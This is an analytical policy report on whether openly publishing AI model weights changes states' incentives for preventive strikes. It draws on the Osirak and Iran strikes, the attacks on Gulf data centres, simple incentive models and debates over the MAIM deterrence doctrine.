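On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also prompted a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Although the programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme before Iraq built a bomb.

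The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how badly a preventive attacker can misjudge its target. The Bush administration argued that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. It called its doctrine preemption, but the war was preventive because there was no good evidence that Iraq was about to attack. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of banned weapons. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory of hidden arming to this war, since the United States could not rule out a hidden programme.

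### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, say Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts believe it secretly continued parts of that work. Israel's attack was preventive, because it aimed to stop a country without a bomb from building one, although Israel described it as preemptive.

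Early estimates of the delay varied widely. Fortune (2025) reported the Defense Intelligence Agency's early finding, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* gives several others. The last row of the table comes from Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

| Who made the estimate | Date | Estimate |
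|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | 23 June 2025 | A setback of a few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | A setback of many years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 29 June 2025 | Iran could resume enrichment within months |
| Pentagon | 2 July 2025 | A setback of one to two years |
| US intelligence agencies | After the strikes, reported in May 2026 | Time needed to build a bomb up from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |

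The last estimate implies a delay of about six months. Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the damage significant when measured by physical destruction and the time Iran would need to fully restore its programme. But Iran would not need to restore the whole programme to build one bomb. It had already enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, which would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to establish where this material is.

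The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop it from getting a bomb. Two months of war left the American estimate unchanged, according to Arab News, though American strikes had mostly hit conventional military targets and Iran's leadership. The estimate may also understate the damage, because Israel has killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. The former inspector David Albright says that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Still, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for up to ten bombs.

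The attacks also made the programme harder to monitor. The IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Such uncertainty can encourage further attacks. In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described new alarm over the Pickaxe Mountain site, which President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

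Enriched uranium, like model weights, takes a long and expensive process to produce and remains useful if an attacker destroys the facility that made it. Destroying Iran's enrichment plants did little to eliminate the uranium it already had. Similarly, an attack on the data centre that trained a model would do little to eliminate weights that the developer had already copied elsewhere.

### Iran's attacks on data centres

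Amazon quickly confirmed that drones had damaged its data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026 (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026). Iran's motives are less clear. An Iranian news agency claimed that the sites were deliberate targets, but Heise's *Iran* cautions that nobody can verify this and that the claim could be a later justification for accidental hits. RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran targeted the Emirati sites deliberately, given how precisely it had hit other targets in the Gulf. It also thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the American or Israeli military used them. It suggests that Iran wanted to raise the economic cost of the war for the Gulf states and the United States, to hit or learn about military computing, or to disrupt daily life.

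CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that Iran or the United States had hit at least five data centres by August, including one in Iran. Iran struck Amazon's Bahrain site again on 21 July, saying that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. CNN dates the first attack there to 30 April, which conflicts with Amazon's statement in March.

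None of Iran's stated reasons for the attacks concerned stopping a rival from developing AI, and Iran was already at war with the United States. The attacks may slow AI investment in the Gulf, since foreign companies could hesitate to build there and insurance has become more expensive, but that side effect does not make the attacks preventive.

They do show how exposed data centres are. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that data centres can be the size of small cities, which makes them hard to hide and extremely costly to defend against physical attack. Their fences and guards are meant to stop intruders and offer no protection against missiles. Cheap drones also caused lasting damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported in September that Amazon could not recover data held only in one of its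 three Emirati zones, and that its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline.

Most customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. A bomb can therefore permanently destroy the only copy of a file, but a developer that has spent a fortune training a model is unlikely to keep just one copy. Even when weights are secret, bombing a data centre mainly destroys computing power.

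### Where the analogy fails

Muskets spread from harbour to harbour over decades, and each new nuclear state needed years to build a programme, even with foreign help. Published weights can reach every country within hours. Northern Māori tribes had years to raid their neighbours before those neighbours had muskets too, and Truman had four years to attack the Soviet Union before it tested a bomb. A government that wanted to stop other states from getting a published model would have almost no time to act once the files were online.

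The spread of published weights would also be irreversible. American officials have considered ground raids to seize the uranium they believe is in tunnels at Isfahan. Such a raid would be dangerous, but if it succeeded, Iran would have less uranium. Seizing one copy of published weights would leave all the others untouched. Nobody can keep count of the copies either, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium and report that some is missing.

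Running a model takes no rare material comparable to enriched uranium. The nearest counterparts are advanced chips and their power supply, which an attacker can locate and destroy. The Modern War Institute considers a scenario in which much of a country's economy depends on a few dozen very large data centres. It notes that most American and Chinese facilities will be on home soil, which gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. Experts told Axios that the Pentagon and other American security agencies would have little spare capacity to replace computing power lost in an attack, particularly in wartime.

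But chips are much harder to control than fissile material. Companies everywhere buy them for ordinary purposes, and running a published model for a few users takes far less computing power than training one. Bombing the largest data centres would therefore do more to delay the next frontier model than to stop people from using an existing one. A government could also overestimate its control over chips, as some American analysts did with fissile material in the 1940s. It might then leave a rival alone, believing it had plenty of time.

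Uranium enriched to 60 percent has few civilian uses, so a large stock of it arouses suspicion. A country that downloads an AI model may want it for hospitals or tax offices, so the download alone is not evidence of a weapons programme. Military and civilian users may also share a data centre, and an attacker usually cannot tell how much of the work there is military, as RUSI points out. Bombing the data centre could interrupt payments and public services, including in countries outside the conflict. This should make an attack provoke more political opposition and be harder to justify in law. These consequences did not deter Iran, which may have wanted the disruption.

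## Does open release give the leading state less reason to strike?

The leading state's motive for a strike would be to keep its lead in AI. Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely, but more likely to start from this motive than from an attempt to prevent a monopoly. If they are right, open release affects the motive that is more likely to lead to war. How much it weakens that motive depends on who publishes the weights and whether an attack could stop them.

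### Why a leader might be likelier to attack

The study assesses the pressure for preventive action with four variables, which Clark quotes from the published version: the characteristics of the expected power shift, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes a rival making excessive demands once it is stronger. Burdette and Demelash apply the variables to three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to war. They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first state to stay ahead.

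A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, whereas a state trying to keep a rival from getting it has to act on a forecast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers with no concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which may make preventive war less likely. A government that used such a system every day would find it harder to dismiss.

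The leading state may also be better equipped to strike. It could use AGI to find targets, break into networks and weaken any retaliation, while a lagging state would have to attack a stronger programme with older tools. This advantage would be small if Fearon is right that AGI gives little leverage over a state with well-protected nuclear forces.

The fourth variable supports the opposite conclusion. The laggard has more to lose, because it may end up under the control of a state that gains a monopoly, while a leading state that loses its monopoly ends up with an equal. Clark quotes the study's claim that leaders might gamble on force if they expected to be "at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction", which describes the laggard's fear better than the leading state's. The laggard also has more opportunities to strike, because it can attack at any time during the race. The leading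 state can fight to preserve a monopoly only if it gets one and keeps it long enough to act.

Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), give some evidence against the ranking. They cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the states that are behind regularly end up in direct military conflict. They also argue that a government trying to keep its project secret would probably centralise it, making it more vulnerable to a single attack. However, players in a war game follow the designers' assumptions about what superintelligence can do, and they face no real retaliation.

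The nuclear record gives the ranking modest support. Israel was the only nuclear-armed state in its region when it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, so both attacks preserved a regional monopoly. The closest example of an attack to prevent such a monopoly is one that Egypt supposedly planned in 1967, which historians dispute. But neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the United States let its own nuclear monopoly end without a war.

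Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. This would be especially likely, they think, if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate. Because their exception is a war to prevent a monopoly, the ranking is best treated as a reasonable guess. It is most convincing for attacks short of war, where the leader's better tools would matter most.

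Beliefs about lasting advantage matter on either view. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also see danger in a race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting lead. They want to deter conflict by making the AI sector more resilient, so that attacks would be less effective. Open release would weaken the expectation of a lasting lead, because anyone could download the leading model.

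Release could also speed up the shift in power. Clark takes the study to imply that preventive attack is less likely if AI spreads slowly through a country's economy and armed forces, because a state that is behind then feels it has time to catch up. Published weights spread quickly between countries, and they may speed up adoption within countries too, since any firm or ministry can build on them without waiting for a supplier. Release would then shorten the lead but also give everyone less time to adjust.

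### What a strike would be worth

A simple calculation shows how much an expected release could change the leader's incentive. Suppose that sole possession of some AI capability is worth D a year to the leading state, compared with sharing it. Each year the rival has a chance r of catching up on its own, and there is a chance u that somebody publishes equivalent weights. The monopoly survives the year only if neither happens, which has a probability of (1 − r)(1 − u). If the leader counts this year in full and discounts later years by δ, its monopoly is worth

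D / (1 − δ(1 − r)(1 − u))

A strike that stops the rival for good sets r to zero. If the strike does nothing to stop the release, the leader gains

D × [1/(1 − δ(1 − u)) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − r)(1 − u))]

and the strike is worthwhile if this exceeds its expected cost, including retaliation.

With invented values of δ = 0.9 and r = 0.3, a strike raises the value of the monopoly from 2.7D to 10D if nobody is going to release the weights, a gain of about 7.3D. If the chance of release is 50 percent a year, the strike raises it only from 1.46D to 1.82D, a gain of 0.36D. The strike stops the rival just as completely in both cases, but in the second the leader will probably lose its monopoly within a year or two anyway.

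The table gives the gain for other probabilities of release. It also covers a strike that only delays the rival by a year and one that stops both the rival and the release.

| Yearly chance of release (u) | Strike stops the rival for good, but not the release | Strike delays the rival by one year, but not the release | Strike stops both for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3D | 0.73D | 7.3D |
| 0.1 | 3.0D | 0.56D | 7.7D |
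| 0.2 | 1.6D | 0.44D | 8.0D |
| 0.5 | 0.36D | 0.20D | 8.5D |

Even a 10 percent annual chance of a release that the leader cannot stop reduces the gain from a permanently successful strike by 60 percent. A strike with expected losses of 2D would be worthwhile at 10 percent but not at 20 percent. At 50 percent, the gain would be at most 0.82D even if the rival were certain to catch up next year.

But few real strikes stop a rival permanently, as the attacks on Iran showed. If a strike delays the rival by one year, a 50 percent chance of release reduces the gain by about 73 percent, from 0.73D to 0.20D, compared with a 95 percent reduction for a permanent strike. The reduction is smaller because a release several years away doesn't affect the gain from a delay that has ended by then. If a cyberattack that delays the rival by a year has an expected loss of 0.1D for the attacker, it remains worthwhile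 in every row of the table. Open release therefore does more to discourage a large attack meant to stop a rival permanently than a series of small acts of sabotage.

Theft reduces the incentive to strike, as release does, if the leader cannot prevent it by attacking. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If the rival has a 30 percent chance per year of stealing the weights whatever happens to its own laboratories, a permanent strike on those laboratories is worth 0.91D even if nobody ever releases weights. Adding a 50 percent chance of release lowers that to 0.18D. So release reduces the incentive most when the leader guards its models well.

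The calculation assumes that a year of monopoly is worth the same whenever it comes, and that a release removes the whole advantage. A leader that needed only one year alone to secure permanent dominance would care about a release next month but not one in three years. Releasing the weights of a model much weaker than the leader's best would remove only part of D.

### Who publishes the weights

If the government of the leading state publishes its own best model, it gives up D voluntarily and has no monopoly to defend. More often, a company decides whether to publish. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI in the United States. Attacking a foreign rival would not stop a company at home from publishing, so the expected release makes a strike less attractive.

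But a government can usually stop its own companies more easily than it can bomb another country. Suppose it could ban release in the example where release has a 50 percent chance of happening. The ban alone would add 1.2D to the value of the monopoly, and the strike alone would add 0.36D. Together they would add 8.5D, more than five times the sum. Each measure adds little by itself because either the rival or a release could still end the monopoly. A government that has banned release therefore has far more to gain from attacking its rival than it had before the ban.

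If the expected publisher is the rival, one attack may stop both the rival's progress and the release. The gain is then 8.5D, as shown in the table's last column. In this case r and u overlap, because a rival able to publish an equivalent model has already caught up. One can think of u as the chance that some laboratory in the rival's country that the leader is not watching builds such a model and publishes it.

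The prospect of release by the target raises the gain from striking it by about a sixth, from 7.3D to 8.5D, whereas the same prospect of release by somebody the leader cannot reach removes almost all of the gain. If both the target and an unreachable laboratory have a 50 percent chance of publishing each year, the gain from striking the target is only about 0.6D. Release by a rival is therefore a serious additional reason to attack only if nobody else is likely to publish something equivalent.

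A third party might be a laboratory in a neutral country or in one of the leader's own allies. The leader could attack it too, but that would bring another country into the conflict, and there may be several such laboratories. Suppose five laboratories, in five countries, each have a 13 percent chance per year of publishing, so there is a 50 percent chance that at least one does. Stopping one of the five along with the rival would raise the gain only from 0.36D to about 0.6D, and the leader would also bear the consequences of a second attack. Several independent publishers therefore give the leader less reason to strike than a single publisher with the same total chance of release, which the leader could hope to stop.

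### Before and after publication

The leader's incentive changes most sharply when the target announces a release date. Suppose the target will certainly publish next year and nobody else will. If the leader does nothing, it gets one more year of monopoly, worth D. If it strikes and permanently stops both the release and the rival, it keeps a monopoly worth 10D, so the strike gains it 9D. The same strike on the day after publication would gain nothing, because the leader would have no monopoly left to preserve.

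The announcement matters for a leader that expected a strike to cost between 7.3D and 9D, and for one that was putting off the decision. A leader that expected a lower cost already had reason to attack, and one that expected a higher cost still has none. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract on preventive action before and after one state reaches AGI, suggests that uncertainty could either strengthen the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or close the danger is. A published date removes the doubt about how close it is. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare discuss such closing "windows" as a cause of preventive war.

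The opportunity to stop the release with a strike may also end before the announced date, because the developer could publish any surviving copy of the finished weights. An attacker that wanted to be sure of stopping the release would have to strike while the model was still in training. A later attack might bring the release forward, since engineers who had just lost their data centre would have little reason to wait for the planned date.

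If the leader cannot stop the release, a limited strike on its rival becomes pointless once the release date is certain. With release a year away, the leader's monopoly will last one more year whether it strikes or not. In Bas and Coe's model, by contrast, war becomes more attractive as the monopoly becomes more likely to end, whatever the cause. The results differ because war in their model settles the dispute for good, so the winner keeps its gains even if the technology later spreads, whereas a limited strike can only protect the monopoly until the release.

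An unstoppable release could therefore make a leader less interested in sabotaging a rival's laboratories and more interested in using its advantage before losing it. In Patell and Guest's model of promises of restraint, a state with a decisive strategic advantage faces a similar pressure, because if it holds back, its rival may develop powerful AI too and erase the advantage. An aggressive state that worries about this will keep a promise of restraint only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gains from domination plus the value the state places on avoiding that risk. Patell and Guest do not apply this to open release, but an approaching release would increase the risk, so the penalty would have to be larger.

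How serious this danger is depends on whether a temporary lead in AI could produce a lasting political result. If Fearon is right, it probably could not against a country with survivable nuclear weapons, but the Musket Wars suggest that it might against a weaker country.

### Would a government that feared losing its lead allow release?

The chance of release and the value of the monopoly are probably linked in practice, though this section has treated them separately so far. A government that believes a monopoly on some model would be decisive has good reason to keep the weights secret, and also has reason to attack a rival that is catching up. A government that sees the model only as a useful product has little reason to do either. Open release may therefore be most common in cases where no government would have attacked anyway.

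Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would face many of the same battlefield obstacles that already make decisive victory in a major war extremely difficult. To the extent that policymakers agree, it expects them to have limited incentives for secrecy and highly accelerated development, and it expects preventive conflict to be unlikely. The paper does not discuss published weights, but on this account openness and peace would go together because both follow from the belief that AGI would not make decisive victory easy. Persuading a frightened government to permit open release would therefore not reduce its fear.

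Suppose, with δ and r as before, that one model is worth 1 a year to its sole owner and has a 50 percent chance of release, while another is worth 100 a year and has no chance of release. The expected release reduces the gain from a strike over the first model from 7.3 to 0.36, but the gain from a strike over the second is 730. Years of open releases without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence about whether a state would strike over the second model.

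Rival governments might work together to prevent open release. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds shared risks such as misuse and proliferation to a game-theoretic model of the race, and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. If so, the leading state and its main rival could agree to keep the weights of dangerous models away from everyone else while still competing with each other.

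The best reply is that governments do not control every release and may recognise the stakes too late. If Rendall and colleagues are right that officials tend to dismiss superintelligence until they have concrete evidence of it, a company could publish a model before its government understood the model's value. Even governments that talk about the stakes do not always act on them. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but also describe an administration determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. An administration that sees regulation of companies as an obstacle to winning may be slow to restrict publication.

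However, a government that has not recognised the stakes is not planning a strike, so an early release prevents an attack only if the government would otherwise have recognised them while it still had a monopoly to defend. For example, a company might publish a model, and others might discover a year later that it was far more useful in war than anyone had thought. By then every state would have it. If the company had kept the model private, its government would have discovered that it alone had a decisive capability, with a rival not far behind.

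Foreign laboratories strengthen the reply because they can publish however quickly the leading government acts. Even if that government classifies every model at home, it has no authority over what a laboratory abroad publishes. High stakes may even encourage a follower to publish. A state that cannot expect to win the race may prefer everyone having the technology to only the leader having it, and a company that is behind may hope to take customers from the leader by giving away what the leader sells.

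But developers behind the leader can end a decisive monopoly only if at least one of them has a model about as good as the leader's, and enough independence to release it under pressure from a government that considers the matter vital. Companies also have less commercial reason to release a model as the stakes rise. A company that gives away a slightly inferior chatbot gains users and loses few sales, but one that gave away a model capable of transforming an economy would forgo enormous revenue. A release that ended the monopoly would therefore most likely come from states or laboratories with political reasons to publish, and a leading state convinced of the stakes would watch them closely.

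## Does open release reassure a state that fears falling behind?

A state that trails in AI may attack because it expects a rival to finish first and then use its advantage against everyone else. Burdette and Demelash think such an attack, meant to prevent a monopoly, is less likely than one meant to preserve a monopoly, but MAIM depends on the first kind. Open release could remove the motive by giving the trailing state its rival's technology with little effort, but that state has to decide whether to attack while the rival's model is still in training. It will hold back only if it believes that the rival will publish the weights and that having them will be enough.

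### Why a trailing state might sabotage its rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out MAIM in their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, threatens its rivals' survival whether or not it can control the system. If it keeps control, it may use the system to dominate them. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes their comparison of such a state to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If the state loses control, the system itself threatens its rivals. They therefore expect rivals to try to disable the project before it succeeds.

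According to Delaney's summary of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the targets would include data centres and the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. MAIM is supposed to deter states from trying for sole dominance because a state that expects such attacks has little to gain from the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare MAIM to the Cold War nuclear standoff. They also think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because a threatening project is relatively easy to sabotage.

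Open release would reduce only one of the two fears in this argument. If a state planned to publish its finished weights, and its rivals believed it, they would have less reason to fear domination. They would still have as much reason to fear that the system would escape control, and perhaps more if they expected careless people to run copies of it. A government prepared to attack over loss of control would attack an open project as readily as a closed one.

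### Balance among rivals, denial to everyone else

The strategy's three parts are deterrence, competitiveness and nonproliferation. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. Nonproliferation means keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It covers the weights of dangerous models as well as advanced chips, since a terrorist who had the weights would not need to train a model.

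The aims of keeping the great powers in balance and preventing proliferation conflict when weights are published. A state that wanted only balance might welcome publication, because it narrows the gap between the powers. But anyone can download published weights, so the files that reassure a rival government also reach the groups that nonproliferation is supposed to exclude.

MAIM avoids the conflict by preventing a monopoly through sabotage of the leader, instead of helping the followers catch up through publication. If sabotage works, nobody has superintelligence for the time being, whereas successful publication gives it to everyone with enough chips. Someone who fears terrorists or a loss of control more than domination by a rival should therefore prefer MAIM, despite its risks, while someone who mainly fears domination has more reason to prefer publication.

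Governments could also share weights privately. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways of averting an attack on an AI project into protecting the project, threatening retaliation, and making peace more attractive to the would-be attacker. Technology-sharing agreements belong to the last group. Giving a rival government a secret copy of a model would reassure it without arming terrorists, as long as both governments guarded the weights well. But the leading state would have to give a valuable secret to a rival it distrusts, and thieves could then steal the weights from either government. Governments left out of the deal would still have as much reason to fear falling behind.

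### The United States as the trailing state

In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), Jacob Stokes treats the United States as the state that might attack to avoid falling behind, a role Americans usually assign to China. Stokes proposes rehearsing an intervention against China. The work doesn't predict whether or when AGI will arrive, but assumes that it is imminent or already exists and examines the rivalry in four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and both have it.

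The report's published summary does not mention military strikes, but news accounts of the full text do. The United States now leads by some months, but The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) describes a scenario in which China makes a surprise breakthrough. In that case, Stokes thinks Washington should consider bombing, possibly before China has finished the system. A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Wilkins quotes a milder possibility, in which the "laggard state" infiltrates or hacks the leader's AGI systems. Stokes thinks such cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

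The arms analyst William Hartung called it the height of recklessness to strike data centres because of what China might or might not do with them. Stokes's own analysis for CNAS gives another reason for caution, stressing that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than other methods, which might sometimes be unworkable. The four phases may also blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, leaving an attacker unsure how much it was preventing and when it had to act.

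Stokes's recommendations show why a state might want its rival to release model weights openly when the rival is ahead, but be reluctant to release its own when it leads. Stokes says the United States should make sure that its technology does not aid China's AI development, which is a reason to keep the best American weights secret. But if China gets to AGI first, Stokes would consider stealing its technology justified, because China has allegedly stolen American intellectual property. Stokes also warns that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to gather technological secrets. If China published its weights, the United States would not need to steal them.

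### Would being first be decisive?

The case for attacking is much weaker if a lead in AI cannot produce a decisive strategic advantage. The usual argument that it could starts with AI helping to build better AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A state whose weapons and industry advanced at that rate might soon be beyond its rivals' reach. Some analysts also fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that let nothing through.

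Fearon replies, according to the editors' summary in Kreps and colleagues, that the defender has too many ways to spoil such a plan. It can build decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and find other ways to deliver a warhead. The attacker can't rehearse against the real target, and it could lose several cities if it made a small error. So even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Patell and Guest also think it is not at all clear that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible. A state seeking one would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, and several demanding technical conditions would all have to hold.

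Fearon's argument about a disarming nuclear strike is convincing, but a trailing state might have other fears. Patell and Guest mention devastating cyberattacks and expertly designed influence operations as other possible uses of powerful AI. A government could keep all its missiles and still worry that a rival would ruin its economy or turn its population against it. States without nuclear weapons have more to worry about, though they are also less able to strike a superpower's data centres and survive the response.

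A state's fear of falling behind can be dangerous even if it is mistaken. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of AI are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is stronger, and both may expect to win a war. One may also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival has already broken into its networks. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to use its weapons, and weaker states that were losing ground might be tempted to automate nuclear launch decisions. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state that believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first".

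If the danger comes partly from ignorance, open release could help by letting a government test the technology it fears. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the riskiest time is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's abilities and intentions. A faster and more transparent race might then be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous in itself, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Open release could make the race more transparent, but only for the models that developers chose to publish.

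### Objections to MAIM

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues criticised MAIM before proposing an alternative. They do not find its threat of sabotage credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The threat could also give a state a reason to hurry, since it might hope to reach superintelligence before anyone attacked and then use it to block the attack.

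Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the logic of nuclear deterrence backwards. The two sides in the Cold War avoided fighting each other directly because neither could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able to strike first and succeed. The RAND critics expect both sides to watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", so that a misreading could start a war.

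*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, partly answers the objection about targets, because its range of sabotage starts with covert cyberattacks. A state that wanted to stop one training run would not have to bomb a whole industry. But weaker sabotage deters less, and a delay of a few months might not discourage a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant.

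Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later published a reply to critics. Patell and Guest quote its claim that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. If this is true, states will be tempted to sabotage their rivals whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a doctrine, even if critics show that the temptation is dangerous. The claim does less to answer the objection about thresholds, because a government that distrusts its rival still has to know when to act, and distrust may lead it to act on poor evidence.

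Much of the disagreement is about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, unevenly across different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. On this view, no single moment offers the chance of total dominance, so a last-minute attack would have nothing to prevent. Powell's model gives a similar result, since bargaining fails only if power shifts too much within one period. Regular publication could help keep each step small. It would help much less if AI suddenly began to improve itself within a few weeks, because the leader could pull far ahead between releases.

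Writing early in 2026, Mazarr saw little sign that either government was thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Most accounts of Chinese official thinking described a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Chinese experts also believed open models, though less powerful, had long-term advantages in influencing how the world uses AI. A government that holds these views has little reason to attack the leader, with or without access to the leader's weights. Mazarr acknowledged that crossing a single visible threshold could change these views.

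Mazarr's alternative combines formal promises not to attack each other's AI progress, better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience against attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Neither proposal relies on open release, but published weights could serve the same purposes in a trailing state. Its engineers could use the leader's model to look for weaknesses in their own networks, and would still have a capable model if someone destroyed their laboratories.

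### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja treat distrust as fixed and do not consider how a state might earn trust. They ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so easily. They call this policy restraint. It requires a commitment that adversaries will believe, and Patell and Guest discuss two ways to make one.

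A costly signal works by changing what a government loses through its choices. One type, called tying hands, is a promise that would be damaging to break. For example, a president could vow in public to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would face embarrassment and distrust if the vow were broken. A government can also pay a cost in advance whatever it does later (a sunk cost), commit to paying over time (an installment cost), or pay in advance and recover some of the money later (a reducible cost).

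A foreclosure guarantee is an action that makes it difficult or impossible for the government to threaten its adversaries' survival, so it does not depend on the government's good intentions.

Powerful AI makes signals harder to believe for two reasons. Patell and Guest call the first the power-shift problem. A promise made today has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger and other states can do far less to punish it. A financial penalty that looks enormous now might be trivial after an AI-driven boom. An aggressive government could therefore act with restraint for years, then break its word once it had a decisive advantage. Tying hands is especially vulnerable because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it.

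The other reason is the type-shift problem. Standard theories of signalling assume that a state's character stays the same, so a signal sent today is evidence of how it will act later. But governments and the people in them change, so an adversary might believe that today's leaders want only peace and still expect them, or their successors, to become more ambitious once domination is within reach.

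Patell and Guest still think restraint could work, because adversaries are unlikely to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use it to destroy them. Adversaries may also expect to catch up later, in which case the promise only has to last until they do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trailing government sees a 40 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that only its rival would get it, and a 50 percent chance that the rival would then make hostile use of it. The chance of disaster is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent, so if disaster would be a loss of 100, the expected loss is 10. An attack that removed the danger at an expected loss of 8 would be worthwhile. If reassurance reduced the chance of hostile use from 50 to 35 percent, the expected loss without an attack would fall to 7,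 and attacking would no longer be worthwhile. A government that was certain the advantage was possible and that only its rival would get it would be much harder to reassure, because it would attack unless it thought the chance of hostile use was below 8 percent.

### Publication as a commitment

Patell and Guest do not apply their test to open release, and publication is not quite restraint in their sense. Restraint means declining to use overwhelming power, whereas publication might stop a state from being the only one to have it. But a trailing state would still ask whether publication, like a promise, would survive a shift in power and a change of leaders. The answers below are this report's, based on their argument.

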